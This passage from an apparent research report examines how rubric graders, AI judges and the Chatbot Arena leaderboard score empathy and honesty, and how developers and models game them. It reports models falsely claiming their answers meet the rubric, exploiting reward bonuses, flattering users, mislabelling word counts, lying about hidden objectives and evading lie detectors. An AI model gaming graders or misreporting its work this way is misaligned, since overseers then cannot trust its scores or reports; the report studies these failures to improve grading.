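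Empathy rubrics could easily have the same imbalance. A developer can list validation, paraphrase and encouragement, which make up much of the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found, but can't list every way of being dismissive. AI judges may also apply a rubric's few penalties poorly. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, the AI judge agreed least with experts on whether a reply dismissed someone's feelings. The problem could be worse for honesty, which depends heavily on avoiding faults such as false claims and unwarranted confidence.

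### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

A model can also raise its score by saying that it has done what the rubric asks. In *OPD Before RL*, a study from Meta and New York University, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prepared small models for rubric training in two ways. In the standard method, the small model learned to copy answers from a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score. In the alternative, the small model wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's word-by-word predictions of how those answers should continue. Both kinds of model then trained on rubric scores from an AI judge, Qwen3-32B.

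After 600 training steps on science questions, models prepared by copying mentioned the rubric or called their own answers correct, well structured or long enough in 75.2% of answers, according to a keyword search. For models prepared the other way, the figure was 1.7%.

One question required a derivation in statistical physics. The copying model wrote that its answer included the derivation and was at least 7,000 words long, and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. The other model wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

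The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for such claims alone. The copying model's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the other model's from 0.894 to 0.889. The second result is less reassuring than it looks, because only 1.7% of that model's answers were regraded, so its average could hardly have fallen much whatever was wrong with the rest.

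A separate comparison avoids that problem because GPT-4o-mini applied the stricter grading to every answer. On the same science benchmark, models prepared by copying trailed the others by only 0.053 at the smaller model size and 0.014 at the larger. Claims of compliance evidently don't dominate the output of every model trained this way.

Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the habit began in the larger model's answers. That model was instructed not to mention the rubric, but some of its answers may still have included claims of compliance, which training then reinforced. Asking the larger model for a complete answer instead of a maximum score didn't solve the problem, because the small model began to write outlines, with lines such as "Discuss the performance implications". The judge gave one of these outlines 30 out of 30. By step 896, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of answers,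 and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

Training also can't correct the problem once every answer to a question gets full marks, because the algorithm learns from differences in score between answers to the same question. By step 600, all eight answers had a perfect score on 41.2% of questions. On those questions, a real derivation earned no more reward than a claim of having written one.

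Many of these claims are false but may not be lies. The small model never saw the rubric it claimed to satisfy, so selection for high scores could explain the claims, as it could explain the invented quotations in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased the reward by adding a bonus to the rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a phrase wishing the user well. In six of eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while its rubric score without the bonus stalled or fell.

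| Training on medical questions | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Rubric only | 47.4 |
| Rubric plus a bonus for good wishes | 43.2 |
| Rubric plus a bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

The bonus was 0.5, apparently added to a score between 0 and 1, and real judges may have much weaker preferences. More generally, models exploited a feature sooner if it tended to appear in good answers early in training, although this pattern rests on six runs. Warm phrases probably appear in good supportive replies, so a model trained on an empathy rubric might learn to exploit them quickly.

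### Rewards for emotional support

Several teams have trained models on rewards for empathy. In *Kardia-R1*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a rubric with five criteria: relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency with a persona, and safety. The rubric made up a third of the reward, and the rest came from naming the user's emotion correctly and following a set format.

An AI judge gave the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 2.59 for empathy. Training it to copy example conversations raised the score to 3.74. Further training with the rubric raised it only to 3.79, while training with a conventional reward model instead lowered it to 3.10. Three psychology experts preferred the rubric-trained model to GPT-4o and a specialised system, but they didn't compare it with the version trained only on examples, so their preference doesn't show that the rubric helped.

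The judge had scored the same five criteria that the reward used. Other tests gave mixed results. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, ran a version of Kardia-R1 on EQBench3, a test of emotional intelligence. Three AI judges all scored it below the original model, by between 8 and 19 points. On a benchmark of conversations with simulated users, all three scored it above the original. Kardia-R1's fixed format may have suited one test better than the other. The team that ran the comparison also has a competing method.

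That method, CARE, writes a new rubric for each turn of a conversation. It divides the weight among understanding the user's situation, validating their feelings, and helping them act. The table shows the results on EMPA, a benchmark that scores whole support conversations.

| AI judge | Original model | Best earlier method | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4 | 52.1 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 28.1 | 83.5 |
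| GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

All three judges ranked CARE first, but their scores for it differ widely. The highest scores came from a judge in the same model family as the one used in training. The shared family can't fully explain the results, because Gemini's scores showed the largest gain over earlier methods.

In a blind comparison, fifteen annotators with psychology-related backgrounds also favored CARE, choosing its reply as the best of three 51.5% of the time. They chose the two earlier methods' replies 23.9% and 24.6% of the time. One version of CARE also asked more questions than the method it was built on, which departs from the usual AI template. However, the annotators weren't the people seeking support, and the comparison didn't include the original model.

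The rubrics matched human preferences only moderately. On 166 pairs of replies that CARE hadn't trained on, the reply people preferred scored higher in 59.4% of cases and lower in 29.1%, with the rest tied. A model trained on such rubrics could still often score well with replies that people like less.

Other developers have avoided checklists. *RLVER* (2025) bases its reward on a simulated user's emotional state at the end of a conversation, scored from 0 to 100, and presents this as a safeguard against reward hacking. The method removes the incentive to tick off criteria, but a high score may reflect either good support or flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that real participants gave higher ratings to sycophantic answers. *Echo-N1* (2025) adds a reward for sounding human to its reward for empathy, which further rewards imitating a caring person.

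None of these four rewards has a separate component for honesty. Huang, Han and colleagues warn that a reward like theirs can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive, and they recommend monitoring deployed systems for manipulation and over-reliance.

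## Who gets better access to graders and rubrics?

Researchers who train a model on a rubric can have an AI judge score as many answers as they can pay for. Human ratings are scarcer, and some developers get far more of them than others. This section separately covers which developers can practise against the graders, whose judgements the ratings represent, and which users get replies as good as the grades suggest. Grading can be fair in one of these respects and unfair in another. For example, a leaderboard could give every developer the same number of attempts but draw all its raters from one country, and a diverse panel of raters could still reward replies that serve some users badly.

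### When gaming costs more for some people

In the theory of *strategic classification*, a grader publishes a rule and candidates then decide whether raising their score is worth what it takes, which may be money, time or the effort of finding out how the scoring works. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) and *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) examine what happens when one group needs more money, time or effort than another to raise its scores.

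Suppose passing a test is worth $10 to every candidate. Candidates can raise their scores without improving their skill, at a cost of $1 per point for members of group A and $2 per point for members of group B. Members of A will pay for up to 10 points and members of B for up to 5. If the pass mark is 70, members of A can pass with a true score as low as 60, while members of B need at least 65.

An examiner who notices the inflation may raise the pass mark to 80. Members of A then need a true score of 70 to pass, and members of B need 75, so a member of B with a true score of 72 fails while an equally able member of A passes. The table is based on the assumption that a true score of 70 is good enough.

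| Pass mark | A passes from | B passes from | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 | 65 | Unqualified members of both groups pass |
| 75 | 65 | 70 | A's members between 65 and 70 pass |
| 80 | 70 | 75 | B's members between 70 and 75 fail |

A pass mark below 75 or above 80 only adds mistakes. Between 75 and 80, the examiner can trade one kind of mistake for the other but can't avoid both. Hu and colleagues prove that, in their model, any sensible single rule wrongly admits people who can game it easily, wrongly rejects people who can't, or does both. Separate pass marks of 80 for A and 75 for B would remove the mistakes, but examiners can rarely treat groups differently, especially when those groups are legally protected.

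Milli and colleagues look at how much effort qualified candidates need to pass. A candidate with a true score of 72 needs three extra points when the pass mark is 75, which takes 3 units of effort in group A and 6 in group B. When the mark is 80, the effort rises to 8 and 16, so the gap between the groups grows from 3 to 8. B's candidate gives up because passing is worth only 10. If one group's effort is a fixed multiple of the other's, a higher mark never narrows the gap.

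The gap can also grow when raising a score by one point takes both groups the same effort, if qualified members of one group tend to start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues found that among 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans had lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. The data support only this difference in starting scores, because the researchers assumed how much effort it takes to raise a score. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) describes a training method that lets a classifier's designer give up some accuracy to reduce such burdens.

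Helping group B with its costs can backfire. Suppose the mark is 75 and the examiner starts paying a quarter of B's costs, so that a point costs B's members 1.5. The groups now differ less in how much they inflate their scores, so if they are equally large and true scores are evenly spread, the examiner can make fewer mistakes than before by raising the mark to 80. But B's members now need a true score of at least 73.3 to pass, so some who used to pass fail. A member of B with a true score of 74 still passes but pays 9 instead of 2. A's members face the higher mark without any help.

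Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy can leave some members of both groups worse off and nobody better off. The harm comes from the examiner raising the pass mark. If it had stayed at 75, B's members would have passed from 68.3 upwards and paid less. Organisations that offer free preparation should therefore check whether the pass mark rises afterwards.

The model counts every added point as inflation, but preparation can also teach a skill or help a nervous candidate show one. The model also assumes that candidates know the rule and weigh exactly what it demands of them. The best evidence on unequal access among AI developers comes from a leaderboard, where one developer's inflated score pushes others down the ranking even though there is no pass mark.

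### Private attempts on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), the comparison website that supplied some of the ratings discussed earlier, vote without knowing which models wrote the answers. They vote on general preference rather than honesty or empathy, so the site is mainly an example here of unequal access to human graders.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and then published only the score of the version they chose. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic laboratories. Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the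 leaderboard.

Cohere also tried the method itself, submitting two identical copies of a model. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the site, answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap. They do, and if the published margins are 95% intervals, chance would produce a gap this large more than a quarter of the time. But a developer who may keep the higher score still benefits from that chance variation.

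How much developers gain is harder to say. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their summary puts it at about 100 points for 10 versions, while their main text puts it at about 50 points for 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests.

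We can compare these figures by assuming that scores are normally distributed. The best of several scores is then a predictable number of standard deviations above their average. In the table, a standard deviation of 5 points gives roughly LMArena's figure, and one of 27 points gives the 50-point gain for 20 versions.

| Versions tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Gain if the standard deviation is 5 points | Gain if it is 27 points |
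|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4 | 23 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 42 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 54 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 61 |

The two sides disagree about how much versions of a model differ. LMArena's simulation used identical submissions, so their scores differed only by chance in the votes. The Decoder reports the objection that this is unrealistic because versions of a model often differ in capability. Cohere's second test supports the objection, since two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, but one pair can't show how much versions usually differ.

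The distinction matters because a score raised by luck drifts back towards the model's true level once new users vote on the released model, as LMArena points out. A version that Arena's users prefer will keep its advantage. LMArena regards this as a benefit, since the site has helped a developer find its best model, but that is right only to the extent that votes track quality. By the earlier calculation on Goodhart's law, much of the lasting gain could come from surface appeal.

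LMArena also denies favouring anyone. It says any developer may test as many versions as the site has capacity for, that it published this policy in March 2024, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. Singh and colleagues believe only some developers knew they could do this. An opportunity open to everyone can still reach mainly the well informed, as Stemig and colleagues found with free information sessions for medical applicants.

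### Votes and prompts as training data

Developers also learn from the Arena what its users ask and which answers they like. A developer that hosts its own model for the Arena receives every prompt sent to that model. According to Singh and colleagues, a developer whose model a third party hosts must rely on public data or request 20% of the data on its model. Developers also receive more prompts when they test more private versions. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three.

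| Developer or type of model | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models together | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models together | 8.9% |

LMArena says the paper puts the share of open models at only 8.8% and that the true figure is 40.9%. But the paper's shares for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the numbers and differ mainly in which models they call open.

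Part of the imbalance came from how often LMArena showed each model. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in 34% of all comparisons, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. LMArena says it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. It dropped 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of the others, a fairly small difference.

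Past prompts help a developer prepare for future ones. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much such data help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different data mixtures. They tested each copy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. For ArenaHard, GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

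| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies trained on Arena data did much better on ArenaHard, which uses Arena prompts, but no better on MMLU, a knowledge test. This suggests that they adapted to the site, though MMLU wouldn't detect other improvements, such as clearer answers. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and the Arena's. But that correlation is across existing models, and a model trained on Arena data might not gain as much with human voters, so the experiment is mainly evidence about AI judges.

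For empathy, the preferences recorded in the votes matter more than the number of votes a developer has. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a preference for agreement on moral and personal matters in Arena data, so developers with more of that data have more examples of this preference, whether or not they want their models to learn it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. It bases this on the work of Singh and colleagues, who found unequal access and adaptation to the site but didn't measure persuasion.

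### How the rules have changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the site's later rules, published in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Later rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Not adopted: the developer receives private results and may withdraw a version |
| Limit private versions, for instance to three at a time | Not adopted: the only limit is the site's capacity |
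| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted |
| Choose comparisons that most reduce uncertainty about the ranking | Partly: public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

In September 2025, LMArena's policy (2025) still made models with high scores more likely to appear. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), made models' chances of appearing "typically uniform" but allowed increases for new and leading models.

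LMArena now marks a model's score as preliminary if it collected the votes before the model's release, until enough new votes arrive. It had originally promised to do this only when a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The new votes correct well for scores that were high by luck, but not for a version chosen because it appeals to Arena users.

Another new rule covers developers who offer a model on the site shortly before its general release and want a score at once. They must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the released one, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Singh and colleagues had complained that nothing guaranteed this match. Developers can still make many private attempts, and the public can't see how many.

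### Whose judgements do the ratings represent?

Arena's voters are volunteers, and according to Singh and colleagues they lean towards software developers. A released sample of 33,000 conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The share of prompts not in English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, but the people who write them may not be typical speakers of those languages.

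A reward model hides disagreement between groups of raters because it predicts one preference for everyone. Suppose raters compare a brisk reply with a gentle one. Raters from one background choose the brisk reply 70% of the time, and raters from another choose it 10% of the time. If the first group supplies 80% of the raters, the brisk reply wins 58% of the votes (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10%), and training will favour it for all users. If the groups are equally large, it wins 40% and training will favour the gentle reply, even though each group's preferences are unchanged.

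Recruiting a representative sample would make the result depend less on who volunteered. But it wouldn't help the smaller group in this example if that group really is 20% of the population, because the majority would still outvote it. Developers need to know who gave each rating to notice the problem, and they may have to let the model answer different people differently to solve it.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) uses pseudonymous identifiers to link each rating to a detailed profile of the rater. Its 1,500 participants came from varied countries and backgrounds and included census-matched samples from the UK and the US. They received no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so their ratings reflect their own standards. The prompts focus on values and controversial topics, where people disagree most.

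PRISM can be used to test whether raters' backgrounds predict their ratings, but all its participants speak English, which leaves out many people whose expectations of comfort or frankness may differ. It also wasn't designed to measure empathy, so groups that rate a political answer differently may still agree about a consoling one.

The research on empathy ratings described earlier, such as that of Kumar and colleagues, mostly compares raters by training or role rather than by culture. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared collections of ratings from different populations, but those raters also judged different prompts under different conditions. Cultural differences in ratings of AI empathy are plausible, but these comparisons don't isolate them.

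### Do all users receive the same empathy?

Even if raters agreed, a model could give some users more of what the raters rewarded. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 to play a doctor telling a patient about a diagnosis. Their 156 prompts varied the illness and the patient's age, gender, education and region (European, African or Asian). The same two models then scored the speeches from 1 to 3 on *affective empathy* (sharing and validating the patient's feelings) and *cognitive empathy* (understanding the patient's perspective).

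| Patient characteristic | Affective empathy according to the AI judges |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | About 2.2–3.0 for Alzheimer's disease, 1.6–2.3 for chronic heart disease |
| Education | Lower for patients with a medical degree than for those with a high-school education |
| Age | Higher for children and older adults, but only when GPT-4o was the judge |
| Region | No significant difference |
| Gender | No significant difference |

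Cognitive empathy scores were about 2.8 to 3.0 for every group, so close to the maximum that the scale could hardly have detected a difference.

Unequal scores can be fair. A patient with a manageable heart condition may want less consolation than one with Alzheimer's disease, and a doctor who falls ill may want technical detail. The models also wrote simpler text for less educated patients. Claude's speeches averaged roughly a seventh-grade reading level for patients with a high-school education or less, and a twelfth-grade level for those with medical degrees. Researchers would have to ask patients whether these adjustments help. If doctors who are ill want as much comfort as anyone else, the models are following a stereotype.

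The judges' scores are also not very reliable. They correlated at less than 0.5 with each other, and GPT-4o scored affective empathy about 0.3 points higher than Claude did. That gap is large on a three-point scale and could hide a modest difference between groups of patients.

Four members of Yao and colleagues' research team rated some of GPT-4o's speeches themselves. They found significantly less affective empathy in speeches to African women than in speeches to European women (p = 0.029), a difference that neither AI judge detected. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that AI judges may miss biases that people can see.

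The evidence for that is thin. The published statistics imply that the test compared about ten speeches per group. It was also one of about six similar comparisons, covering two kinds of empathy and three kinds of rater. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 16% of the time. The raters were not the patients themselves. They had read the prompts and knew which patient each speech addressed, so their expectations may have affected their scores.

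A better test would remove the patient's region from the speeches before people rate them. Researchers could also show the same speech to different raters with different patient descriptions, to see whether the description alone changes the score. Ten speeches are too few to conclude that a model treats people differently, but a developer still can't assume from the AI judges' results that its model treats everyone alike.

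Real users seldom state their region and education outright. Models may infer them from spelling, dialect or a stored history, and respond more or less strongly than they did to these prompts. Honesty could also vary between users, since invented user profiles made models more sycophantic in tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

### Secret or public rubrics?

Hiding a rubric to prevent gaming makes gaming harder most of all for people without connections, according to the theory that some people find gaming harder than others do. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who traded advice in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's recommendations. They also describe high-achieving students from poor families who don't apply to selective colleges, apparently because they have less information about them.

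In the earlier example, if publishing a free guide lowers group B's cost per point from 2 to 1, the same as A's, then a pass mark of 80 admits exactly those people whose true score is 70 or more. Both groups' scores are still inflated, but by the same amount, so the examiner can allow for it.

But publication may make gaming easier for everyone. Suppose it lowers the cost to 0.25 per point for both groups on a test with a maximum of 100. Any candidate can now add up to 40 points, so everyone with a true score of 60 or more can pass even if the pass mark is 100. The test is then fair between the groups, but it can't be used to distinguish candidates whose true score is 60 from those whose true score is 70.

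Human examinations are usually closer to the first case, because memorising a phrase for every possible patient takes time. Judging by the small follow-up, the Belgian booklet of sample questions reached applicants from all backgrounds without making scores useless. A model is more likely to resemble the second case, because a developer can use a published rubric as a training reward. Developers with the most computing power and the best AI judges can do this most thoroughly, so publishing the criteria doesn't fully equalise access either.

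A secret rubric protects a test only if the organisation running it also limits how often anyone can get a score. Arena's voters have no written rubric to leak, but a developer can still submit 27 versions of a model and keep the one that scores highest.

Keeping a rubric secret also prevents outsiders from criticising it. Mahmoud and colleagues showed that their medical rubrics rewarded added text, which they could do only because they were able to count the criteria. Users have an interest in knowing about such faults.

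A testing organisation could announce that it scores whether a reply uses what the person wrote and corrects false claims, but keep the test conversations secret, as the MASK benchmark does with some of its examples. This stops developers from training on the exact conversations, but stock phrases suit hidden conversations about as well as published ones. The hidden set should therefore include conversations where the stock phrases are wrong, such as those in which the user shares good news or asks to be contradicted. The organisation must also replace conversations over time, since every scored attempt reveals a little about them, and it mustn't show them to favoured partners first.

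**Equal testing quotas** would stop developers from gaining an advantage by making more attempts than their rivals. If every developer may test three versions, each can expect a best score 0.85 standard deviations above its average. If one developer tests 27 versions and a rival tests one, the first can expect an advantage of 2.00 standard deviations from the extra attempts. Large companies might object that they develop more models and need more tests. They could also evade a quota by submitting through partners, or practise elsewhere with paid raters and AI judges. A quota equalises access to only one set of graders, so it is most useful when those graders are hard to imitate.

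**Disclosure of private attempts.** A leaderboard could print beside each score how many versions the developer had tested. Readers could then discount a best-of-27 result, but to judge by how much, they would need to know how widely the versions' scores varied. Publishing all the scores, as Singh and colleagues recommend, would show this. LMArena says that its policy has always been to publish results only for publicly available models, and developers may not want competitors to study unreleased ones. Listing the scores without the versions' names would address much of that concern. Disclosure wouldn't lower anyone's costs, so a small laboratory with one attempt would still be at a disadvantage, but readers could see that disadvantage.

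For human candidates, the case for publishing criteria and worked examples is fairly strong, provided that the examiner doesn't respond by raising the standard for those with the least help. For models, a better starting point is to publish the principles, hide the test conversations, limit the number of scored attempts, and publish a record of those attempts. The limit is needed because repeated scoring leaks information about the hidden conversations, and the record lets outsiders check that the limit was kept.

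## Which changes to grading reduce gaming?

Limiting how often developers can test against a grader does not fix the grader's faults. A grader that rewards stock phrases will still reward them. Researchers have therefore also tried changing how answers are graded, with each method addressing a particular fault. Most tests of these methods used AI judges and factual questions, so they are only indirect evidence about how people grade empathy.

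### Noisy raters

Using better-trained raters could make ratings more consistent. In the comparison by Kumar and colleagues, experts agreed with one another much more closely than crowd workers agreed with the experts. But training costs money, and raters who train together may pick up the same habits.

A cheaper remedy is an *anchored scale*, which describes each score with an example. For "shows understanding", a 2 might be "That sounds hard", and a 5 might be a reply that uses details from the person's message to explain why the situation hurts. Anchors should especially help with crowd workers' leniency, because they define a middling score. The closest test used AI judges. When Huang and colleagues reworded a rubric around countable features, strong judges' scores moved much closer together, but the scores may not have become more valid.

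More detailed instructions don't always help. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of instructing AI judges on essays, biology tasks and attempts to get past a model's safeguards, all of which experts had already scored. A single rubric reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline AI judges. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. None of the tasks involved empathy, but breaking "empathy" into twenty items may not make the total score more accurate either.

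Averaging several raters' scores also reduces noise. If one rater's scores have reliability r, the *Spearman-Brown formula* gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.35, the average of four raters' scores has a reliability of 4 × 0.35 / (1 + 3 × 0.35) = 1.40 / 2.05, or about 0.68. The formula assumes that the raters are equally reliable and that their errors are independent.

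Averaging can't remove a bias that the raters share. In the earlier example, surface appeal varies three times as much as quality and is unrelated to it. If every rater responds to both in the same way and only their remaining errors differ, adding raters makes the average more reliable, but its correlation with quality never exceeds 0.50.

| Raters averaged | Reliability | Correlation with quality |
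|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Human raters share many of their errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, and the most common rating was right 80.6% of the time. If the errors had been independent and the sentences equally difficult, a majority of five such raters would have been right about 90% of the time. Evidently, some sentences misled most of the people who checked them, and hiring more raters of the same kind would not correct those errors.

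### Length, style and labels

Graders can adjust for a shared preference, such as one for longer answers, if they can measure the preferred feature. AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, added a score in 2024 that controls for answer length. The method uses a statistical model to estimate how much the difference in length, among other factors, affects the chance of winning. It then estimates how often the model being tested would win if the answers were equally long.

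Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, a log-odds of 0.41. Its answers are 200 words longer than its rival's, and every extra 100 words adds 0.1 to the log-odds. Subtracting the 0.2 due to length leaves 0.21, an adjusted win rate of about 55%. Arena's *style control* applies the same idea to human votes and also adjusts for formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text.

Adjustment can change which training method looks best. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on rubrics from several sources, including its own method, RubricArmor, and an earlier one, ChasingTail. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, then compared the answers on AlpacaEval.

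| Model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 28.9% |
| Trained on ChasingTail rubrics | 40.0% | 31.9% |
| Trained on RubricArmor rubrics | 39.6% | 33.6% |

ChasingTail's gain shrinks from 12.3 points to 3.0 after adjustment, and RubricArmor's from 11.9 to 4.7. In both cases, most of the apparent improvement was associated with longer answers.

Some of the lost points may have been deserved. A longer reply to someone in distress may be better because it deals with more of what they wrote, and adjusting for length removes credit for that as well as for padding. The risk is greater when the adjusted feature is closer to the quality being graded. If a developer adjusted empathy scores for the number of validating phrases, a reply that validated the right feeling at the right moment would get no credit for it.

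Editing replies would separate the effect of padding from that of useful content better than a statistical adjustment can. A developer could pad some replies without adding anything useful, have people rate both versions, and subtract only the effect of the padding from the ratings. Chen and colleagues used this kind of edit to test AI judges on scientific claims.

Adjustment also works only for features that someone has measured. Controlling for length would not have revealed the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found in AI replies.

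**Blinding**, or hiding who wrote a reply, removes a different influence, such as the penalty Rubin and colleagues found for replies labelled as AI-written. A developer comparing two chatbots should hide their names for the same reason. But raters can still see the style, and those who have read many replies from one model may recognise the model by it.

### Honesty that the text doesn't reveal

The MASK benchmark catches some lies by comparing a model's statements with beliefs that researchers elicit separately. Another approach is to train models to report their own lapses. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. After answering, the model receives an instruction to write a "confession", a report that lists what a good answer should have done, whether its answer did it, and any uncertainties. An AI judge rewards the confession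 only for honesty, and admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the original answer.

This can work even if the judge makes mistakes. If the judge accepts half of false denials, an honest admission still scores higher on average as long as the judge confirms more than half of honest admissions. Barak and colleagues expect this to be the usual case, because checking one fault that the model points out is easier than searching a whole answer for faults. The argument is weaker for faults that leave no trace. If the judge accepted 90% of false denials, honest admissions would score higher only if it confirmed more than 90% of them.

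OpenAI tested the idea with a deliberately weak AI judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to put the required number after a sentence, such as "(12)", even when the sentence had a different number of words. During training, the judge became worse at detecting these failures in the answers. The same judge also scored the confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

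In a follow-up with newer training, the researchers tested for misbehaviour on several tasks that differed from the training tasks. When a model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the behaviour as a failure instead of saying it was unsure. Results appeared to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, but most of those cases were borderline because the model admitted giving wrong answers without admitting why. OpenAI ran these tests on its own method and used AI judges for the classification.

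Confessions are less reliable when a model is confused than when it breaks a rule knowingly. They may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. A monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the model's written reasoning, although some of those tests weren't about wrongdoing. Confessions are better suited to grading honesty than empathy. A model might admit that it invented a quotation or agreed with a claim it considered false, but it has no comparable fact to report about whether its sympathy was sincere.

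*Spilling the Beans* (2025) tests a simpler kind of training, in which a model makes occasional factual mistakes and admits them when asked. The habit carried over to more serious cases, in which researchers gave models a hidden objective along with the user's task and then questioned them about it. Questioning detected the hidden objectives almost perfectly in trained models (an F1 score of 0.98) and not at all in the original model, which lied. However, these models had explicit instructions they could report. A tendency to flatter that developed during training on ratings may be harder for a model to describe.

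Developers could also use lie detectors when labelling training data. However, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that this can make models either more honest or better at evading the detector, depending on the training.

### Rubrics that models learn to exploit

A stronger AI judge wrongly credits fewer criteria, but a model can still learn to satisfy the same fixed list every time. *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. The judge scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns no credit for it on steps that leave that criterion out.

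The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, a stronger AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored answers to separate test questions. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. "Late in training" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge's best score, no dropout | 31.2 | 67.5 |
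| Stronger judge's score late in training, no dropout | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| Stronger judge's score late in training, about half the criteria dropped | 30.1 | 57.4 |
| Criteria credited only by the training judge, no dropout | 40.4% | 37.3% |
| Criteria credited only by the training judge, about half dropped | 37.2% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. A developer would have done better to end ordinary training at its best point, where the score was higher in both subjects than the late average with dropout. The highest of many scores is partly luck, but luck can't plausibly explain a ten-point difference in science. Finding the best point requires a better judge than the one used for training. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, which is affordable for occasional checks but expensive for scoring every training answer.

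Dropout also works poorly when several criteria are nearly the same. Suppose an empathy rubric includes "acknowledges the feeling", "validates the emotion" and "shows that the reaction is understandable". If each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear on only one step in eight. "That sounds really stressful" would still earn points on the other seven. A variant called *block dropout* removes similar criteria together, so all three would disappear on half the steps. It raised the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

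Almost every result comes from a single training run. Both AI judges used rubrics, so the tests can't detect harm from anything the rubrics leave out. With about 60% of the medical criteria dropped, scores late in training fell below those without dropout.

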